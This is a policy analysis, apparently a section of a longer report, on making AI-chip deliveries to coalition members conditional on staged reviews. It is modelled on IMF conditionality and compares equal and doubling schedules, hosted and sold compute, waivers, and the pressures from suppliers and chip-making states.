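*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests making benefits conditional on taking part in international agreements on AI safety. They point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud compute. A staged scheme requires this flexibility, though they present it mainly as a way to fit support to different users.

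They also worry that a leading AI state could break its promise of compute after a poorer country had planned around it, or impose new trade controls and then offer to ease them in return for concessions. The record on foreign aid gives reason for doubt, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft treaty, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, which gives other states a reason to join. The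 treaty's stages, which start with transparency measures, increase members' obligations but do not cover the supply of chips.

Other proposals use similar incentives. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would share the benefits of joint research equitably among member states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several ways to attract members, including a certification scheme whose members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that uses access to the newest chips as both reward and penalty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for building verification into the chips themselves.

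These proposals either grant the benefit on entry or don't specify when members would receive it. None appears to adopt the IMF's model, in which each instalment depends on a review of the recipient's conduct since the last one.

### A five-year schedule

In the hypothetical schedule below, a coalition promises a member 310,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, over five years. This is well below the 500,000 a year in the preliminary plan for the United Arab Emirates, but it would be a lot for most countries. The member receives the first of five deliveries on admission, after completing some prior actions, and must pass a review before each later one.

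| Year | Equal deliveries | Delivered in total | Doubling deliveries | Delivered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 62,000 (20%) | 10,000 | 10,000 (3%) |
| 2 | 62,000 | 124,000 (40%) | 20,000 | 30,000 (10%) |
| 3 | 62,000 | 186,000 (60%) | 40,000 | 70,000 (23%) |
| 4 | 62,000 | 248,000 (80%) | 80,000 | 150,000 (48%) |
| 5 | 62,000 | 310,000 (100%) | 160,000 | 310,000 (100%) |

After year three, the member has 60 percent of its chips if deliveries are equal and 23 percent if they double. In the small model, suppose the chips are worth 100 in total and each set of conditions imposes the usual burden of 12. Securing compliance to the end then requires that at least 60 percent of breaches lead to a permanent stop under equal deliveries, but only about 23 percent under doubling ones. The plausible range for the IMF was 10 to 35 percent, so a coalition no stricter than the IMF might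 keep the member compliant with doubling deliveries but not with equal ones.

If each delivery consists of the latest model, counting chips overstates how much of the total computing power the member gets early. If chip performance doubles every two years, a chip delivered in year five is four times as fast as one delivered in year one. After year three, the member has therefore received 39 percent of the total computing power under the equal schedule and 12 percent under the doubling schedule. A coalition can back-load computing power somewhat just by promising equal numbers of the newest chips in every delivery.

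Members need a lot of patience to accept the doubling schedule. In the small model, a member that values next year's chips at less than about two-thirds of this year's would refuse it, even if a breach were certain to end the supply. But a country with one small data center could hardly use 62,000 chips in its first year anyway.

### The same chips, hosted abroad

Now suppose the coalition keeps the 310,000 chips outside the member's territory and the member uses them remotely. A suspension would cut off the member's use of chips already in service as well as later deliveries. The table shows what the provider could still withhold just after each delivery, in thousands of chip-years. One chip-year is one chip working for one year, and each chip lasts five years.

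| Just after the delivery in | Equal, sold | Equal, hosted | Doubling, sold | Doubling, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,240 | 1,550 | 1,500 | 1,550 |
| Year 2 | 930 | 1,488 | 1,400 | 1,540 |
| Year 3 | 620 | 1,364 | 1,200 | 1,510 |
| Year 4 | 310 | 1,178 | 800 | 1,440 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 930 | 0 | 1,290 |

Hosting the chips affects leverage more than the delivery schedule does. In every year, a provider that hosts chips delivered in equal installments can withhold more compute than one that sells them on the doubling schedule. A coalition that hosts the chips could therefore supply an impatient member faster without giving up its leverage.

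The figures somewhat overstate the advantage of hosting. They count a four-year-old chip as being as useful as a new one, and they omit the trained models that a member may have copied out. A provider may also be more reluctant to switch off machines that a hospital is using than to delay a shipment, which would lower q, the chance that a breach stops the supply.

### The year after the last delivery

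The main problem with selling the chips is that the coalition has none left to withhold after the last delivery, as the zeros in the table show. Under the doubling schedule, more than half of all the chips depend on the last review, so the member has a strong reason to pass it. Once that delivery arrives, the member could send the inspectors home and keep all 310,000 chips.

Hosting the chips delays the provider's loss of leverage. With equal deliveries, the provider could still withhold 620,000 chip-years at the start of year six and 186,000 at the start of year eight. It would have nothing left to withhold once the last chips wore out at the end of year nine.

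To keep its leverage, the coalition has to keep providing something. If chips last five years, a member with 310,000 of them from equal annual deliveries needs 62,000 replacements a year from year six onwards. The coalition could keep supplying 62,000 after each annual review, so there would never be a last tranche. A member that owned its chips and broke the agreement would then lose a fifth of its original stock to age each year. This resembles Ray's model of lending, in which good terms can keep a borrower to its agreement because they have no end date.

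After the doubling schedule, only 10,000 chips would wear out in year six, so the coalition would have to spread the replacements more evenly or add another benefit, such as access to new models. Either way, the provider commits to supplying chips indefinitely and the member accepts reviews for just as long, which some governments would refuse to do.

### Conditions that a reviewer can check

Failed IMF programs tend to have long lists of binding conditions, and the clearest successes in the case histories were specific steps that officials could take before a review. A coalition might therefore set five conditions for its members: accounting for every chip, admitting inspectors, reporting large customers, registering large training runs in advance, and meeting a security standard.

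These are mostly actions, but the conditions could instead be outcomes, such as an end to smuggling. The IMF staff paper *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002) compares the two approaches. Conditions on outcomes let a government choose its own methods, but they also penalise it for events outside its control, and it may reach the target by bad means. A member whose chips depended on reporting no smuggling would have a reason not to look for any. The IMF staff favoured a mix, with more room for outcomes in slow reforms than in emergencies.

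They also described a trade-off in monitoring. More conditions and tighter margins catch more real breaches but also raise more false alarms, which make the borrower less sure of getting its money. They found that the number of prior actions made no significant difference to a program's later success once they controlled for the country's track record. A coalition would therefore probably learn little about a new member from a long entrance test, and might learn more from a small first delivery.

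### Who reviews and who decides

Scher and colleagues propose a technical body to coordinate monitoring and a separate Executive Council to make the main decisions. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If Stone is right that the IMF's large shareholders get suspensions shortened for friendly countries, a veto would be the most likely way for enforcement to fail.

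As an exception, the draft also lets the head of the technical body tighten certain limits at once when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A coalition could reverse that default for suspensions, so that the reviewer's hold on a delivery would stay in force until a majority of the Council voted to lift it and published its reasons. A government that wanted to protect a friend would then need majority support, whereas a veto would let it act alone.

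O'Keefe would add peer evaluation, in which members assess one another. He takes the idea partly from the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body. Peer evaluation gives more countries a say, but members that expect to be assessed next may be lenient with each other.

### Waivers, partial holds and a way back

A coalition could publish grounds for waivers much like the IMF's. When a program's main assumptions have changed greatly, the IMF has generally preferred a new program to repeated repairs of the old one. The coalition could also limit the number of waivers.

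Two waivers would be a reasonable limit for this schedule. Suppose a member that is honestly trying has an independent 15 percent chance of missing something at each of the four reviews. With one waiver, it has an 11 percent chance of losing chips through bad luck. With two, the chance falls to about 1 percent, so a third would mainly help a member that wasn't trying. But real misfortunes can last through several reviews, so after a disaster the coalition should postpone the review, as the IMF did after Sri Lanka's cyclone, and save the waivers for ordinary misses.

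For smaller breaches, the coalition could hold back part of a delivery. If a member missed one of the five conditions in year four, it would receive 64,000 of its 80,000 chips at once and the other 16,000 when it had met that condition. Hosting makes this easier, because the provider can reduce a member's share of the machines by any amount. But small penalties don't deter large breaches, so a member that diverted chips or expelled inspectors should lose the whole delivery and every later one until it qualified again.

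A suspended member also needs to know how to qualify for deliveries again. It might have to pass six months of inspections without receiving new chips, as in an IMF staff-monitored program. An easy return could make suspension a weak penalty. At the review before the fourth delivery, the member has 240,000 chips still to come. If it discounts the future by 10 percent a year, delaying them all by a year is equivalent to losing about 22,000 chips. Forfeiting a quarter of the fourth delivery as well would raise that loss to about 40,000. The coalition could give the forfeited chips to members in good standing, as Svensson proposed for aid money, so that refusing one member would help others.

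The provider should also make binding commitments. Dennis and colleagues want any promise to share benefits to come with credible assurances. The coalition could order the chips in advance and release a member from its obligations if a delivery was late and the member had not received a negative review.

### Suppliers want to sell

Chip companies have reason to oppose any schedule that makes customers wait. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics of the Diffusion Rule, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called its tiers unrealistic and unenforceable and complained that they kept American companies out of key markets. Egan argues more broadly that the United States should actively supply partners while it still leads, though she would keep frontier AI training at home and among its closest allies.

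The best reply is that a schedule delays sales without reducing them. At a constant price per chip and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the doubling schedule is worth about 11 percent less to the seller than equal deliveries. Advance payments could cover that loss. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that manufacturers could gain access to more markets by accepting verification. Nvidia has already made its own monitoring a condition of partnership for some cloud companies.

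This reply is strongest while chips are scarce. A supplier with unsold chips would press its government to approve the next delivery regardless of what the reviewer found. If two suppliers competed for the same member, each would fear that the other would deliver first, so their governments would have to license sales jointly.

### Some members make the machines

The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's account, but no single country controls all of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If a coalition threatened to withhold chips from the Netherlands, the Dutch government could threaten to withhold ASML's machines.

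A country that can make its own chips could also leave the coalition slowly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, but acknowledges that such a country could gradually go back to making chips without them.

A coalition should treat these countries as joint providers and keep the delivery schedule for members that import. Each provider depends on equipment or materials from the others, so they can hold one another to the agreement by threatening to withhold supplies. A slow exit would also give the others time to respond. The providers could still disagree, and one of them could keep supplying a suspended member. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to stop powerful members from acting alone.

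China is the hardest case. O'Keefe thinks his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. Scher and colleagues deal with this by giving China a seat on the Council from the start, but a state with that much power over the agreement is unlikely to accept reviews as a condition of access to its own chips.

### Reviews are slow and AI is fast

Even a review every six months may come too late. Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, an estimate near the low end of the published range. Even at that rate, a training run within a fixed compute limit could reach a capability that had taken 1.7 times as much compute six months earlier. Reviews can also run late. In 2002 the IMF reported that about two-thirds of its reviews had run more than a month late, and over a third more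 than four months late. A four-month delay would extend the gap between reviews to ten months and raise the factor to about 2.5. Dennis and colleagues likewise warn that traditional UN processes often move too slowly for AI.

The coalition can address much of this by keeping urgent decisions out of the reviews. The limit on training runs could fall every month according to a published formula. Location checks and inspectors' access could be continuous conditions, like the IMF's ban on new foreign arrears, and a failure would immediately suspend hosted compute or the next shipment. The scheduled review would then be needed only to decide whether to make the next delivery.

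Late reviews would still hurt members that had done nothing wrong. A deadline for each review would help. If the reviewer had not reported a breach by then, the coalition would have to deliver, say, half of the chips. Delivering all of them would give a member a reason to stall the review.

None of this helps if a new method suddenly makes training far cheaper or lets developers use ordinary computers. However quickly the coalition met, controlling compute would no longer give it leverage.

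### Members may build their own

Conditions could push members towards other sources of compute. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions may alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. She notes that China is investing nearly $100 billion in chips through a single state fund. Governments that value technological independence would object to permanent reviews even if they meant to comply.

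Few members could make advanced chips themselves, however. Dennis and colleagues note that this takes a lot of capital and expertise and may be viable only where advanced manufacturing already exists. For most members, the realistic alternative is another supplier, so the coalition's offer has to be better than that supplier's, even with the conditions attached. The coalition should leave out commercial demands, such as exclusive use of the provider's cloud or a ban on developing competing models, because these would hold back the member's own industry. It could also promise never to cut off a basic allowance for hospitals and other public services. Exempting 31,000 chips would reduce the coalition's leverage by a tenth but remove one of the strongest arguments against joining.

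The doubling schedule is vulnerable to this objection. A member with only 70,000 chips after three years has the motive and the time to look elsewhere, and it may sign with someone else before the larger deliveries arrive. A compromise would be to deliver 20,000, 35,000, 55,000, 80,000 and 120,000 chips. The member would then have 110,000 after year three, but in the small model the coalition would have to follow through on about 31 percent of breaches, compared with 23 percent under the doubling schedule.
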